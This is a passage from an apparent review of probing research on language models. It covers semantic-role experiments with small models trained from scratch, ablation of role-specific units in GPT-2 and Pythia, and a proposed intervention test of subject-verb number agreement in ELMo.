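In the base models, changing the vectors has the most effect near the layer where the probe does best, but in the instruct models the effect peaks ten layers higher. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction training moves the layer where the output can use the information. The ten-layer shift is tentative, because there are so few items and only one pair of models that differ just in this training. But it does show that the layer where a probe does best can be far from the layer where the model's answer depends on the vectors.

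### Semantic roles in models trained from scratch

Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small language models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, then tested how much the models had learned about semantic roles. The task was to mark the words in a sentence that answer a question. For "The dog took a long walk in the park" and "Who took a walk?", the answer is "the dog".

They compared three versions of each model. In one, the layers above the word table had random weights. In another, those layers kept their weights from language-model training and stayed frozen. In both, further training adjusted only the word table and a linear step that marks the start and end of the answer. In the fully trained version, it adjusted everything. F1 measures how much the predicted and correct answers overlap:

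| Parameters above the word table | Random layers | Frozen layers | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Language-model training raised the score by 12 to 19 points over random layers. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that some understanding of semantic roles emerges without labelled roles, although training the whole model on the task adds another 8 to 21 points.

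Most of the 12 to 19 points, however, depend on changing the table of word vectors. Griffiths and Musolesi had left it trainable because the input included a marker between question and sentence that had never been used that way in the models' training. In a stricter test, they froze every vector in the table except the marker's. The advantage over random layers was then 3.6 points in the largest model, 2.7 in the next largest, and indistinguishable from zero in the two smallest.

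The layers above the word table must still supply anything that depends on word order, but training can adjust the words' vectors until the frozen layers' responses suit the task. The 12 to 19 points thus measure what pretrained layers can do with a word table fitted to the task, which can overstate what they do with the original table. The stricter test probably understates it, since a single trainable marker may not be enough to adapt the network to the task. The probes that gave GloVe and ELMo their scores did not change the word table, so in this respect they are closer to the stricter test.

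Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for individual units that respond to particular roles and switched them off. In the smaller GPT-2, switching off the units for agents (ARG0) lowered F1 on agents by 9.4 points, while switching off random units had almost no effect. In the larger GPT-2, the loss was only 0.8 points. Pythia showed the same trend, from a loss of 8.3 points in the smallest version to no clear effect in the largest. Larger models apparently spread the information over more units, so no small group is essential.

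In the models trained from scratch, removing agent units even raised the largest model's F1 on agents by 14.4 points. But those figures come from single runs, and the model was trained further after the removal, so it may have reorganised.

All these experiments measure answers from a question-answering step that Griffiths and Musolesi added and trained, so the results show which units that step depends on. Amnesic probing measures the words the model itself predicts, so it is a better test of whether the model uses roles in its original task.

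### Evidence that would connect a score to use

A correlation across models would be one kind of evidence that they use the structure. If encoders with higher probe scores for agreement also chose correctly between *was* and *were* more often, the scores would at least predict some behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues found no such relation for syntax. Even a strong correlation could arise because better models do better at both tasks.

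A stronger test would change a single property and predict the result in advance. ELMo suits this test because its left-to-right network predicts the next word. After "The lawyers near the judge", it should give *were* a higher probability than *was*. A researcher could train a probe on layer 1 to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, use the probe to change the vectors from plural to singular, and run the rest of the network on the changed vectors. If ELMo uses the information the probe found, the probabilities should shift towards *was*.

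An LSTM passes its state on to the next word as well as to the layer above. Changing only the vectors that go up to layer 2 would leave the original number in the state that layer 1 carries forward. The intervention would have to change both, or a lack of effect would prove little.

The shift should be much larger than one caused by an equally large change in a random direction. Predictions that don't depend on number, such as whether a verb or a noun comes next, should stay about the same. The test should also use nouns absent from the probe's training data, since Lu and colleagues' results show that a probe can easily learn particular words instead of a relation. Repeating the experiment on ELMo's second layer would show whether the layer with the higher probe score also influences predictions more.

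No equivalent test exists for GloVe alone, because it has no later layers that could use the information in its vectors. Such a test would require a network that takes GloVe's vectors as input, and the result would also depend on that network's training.
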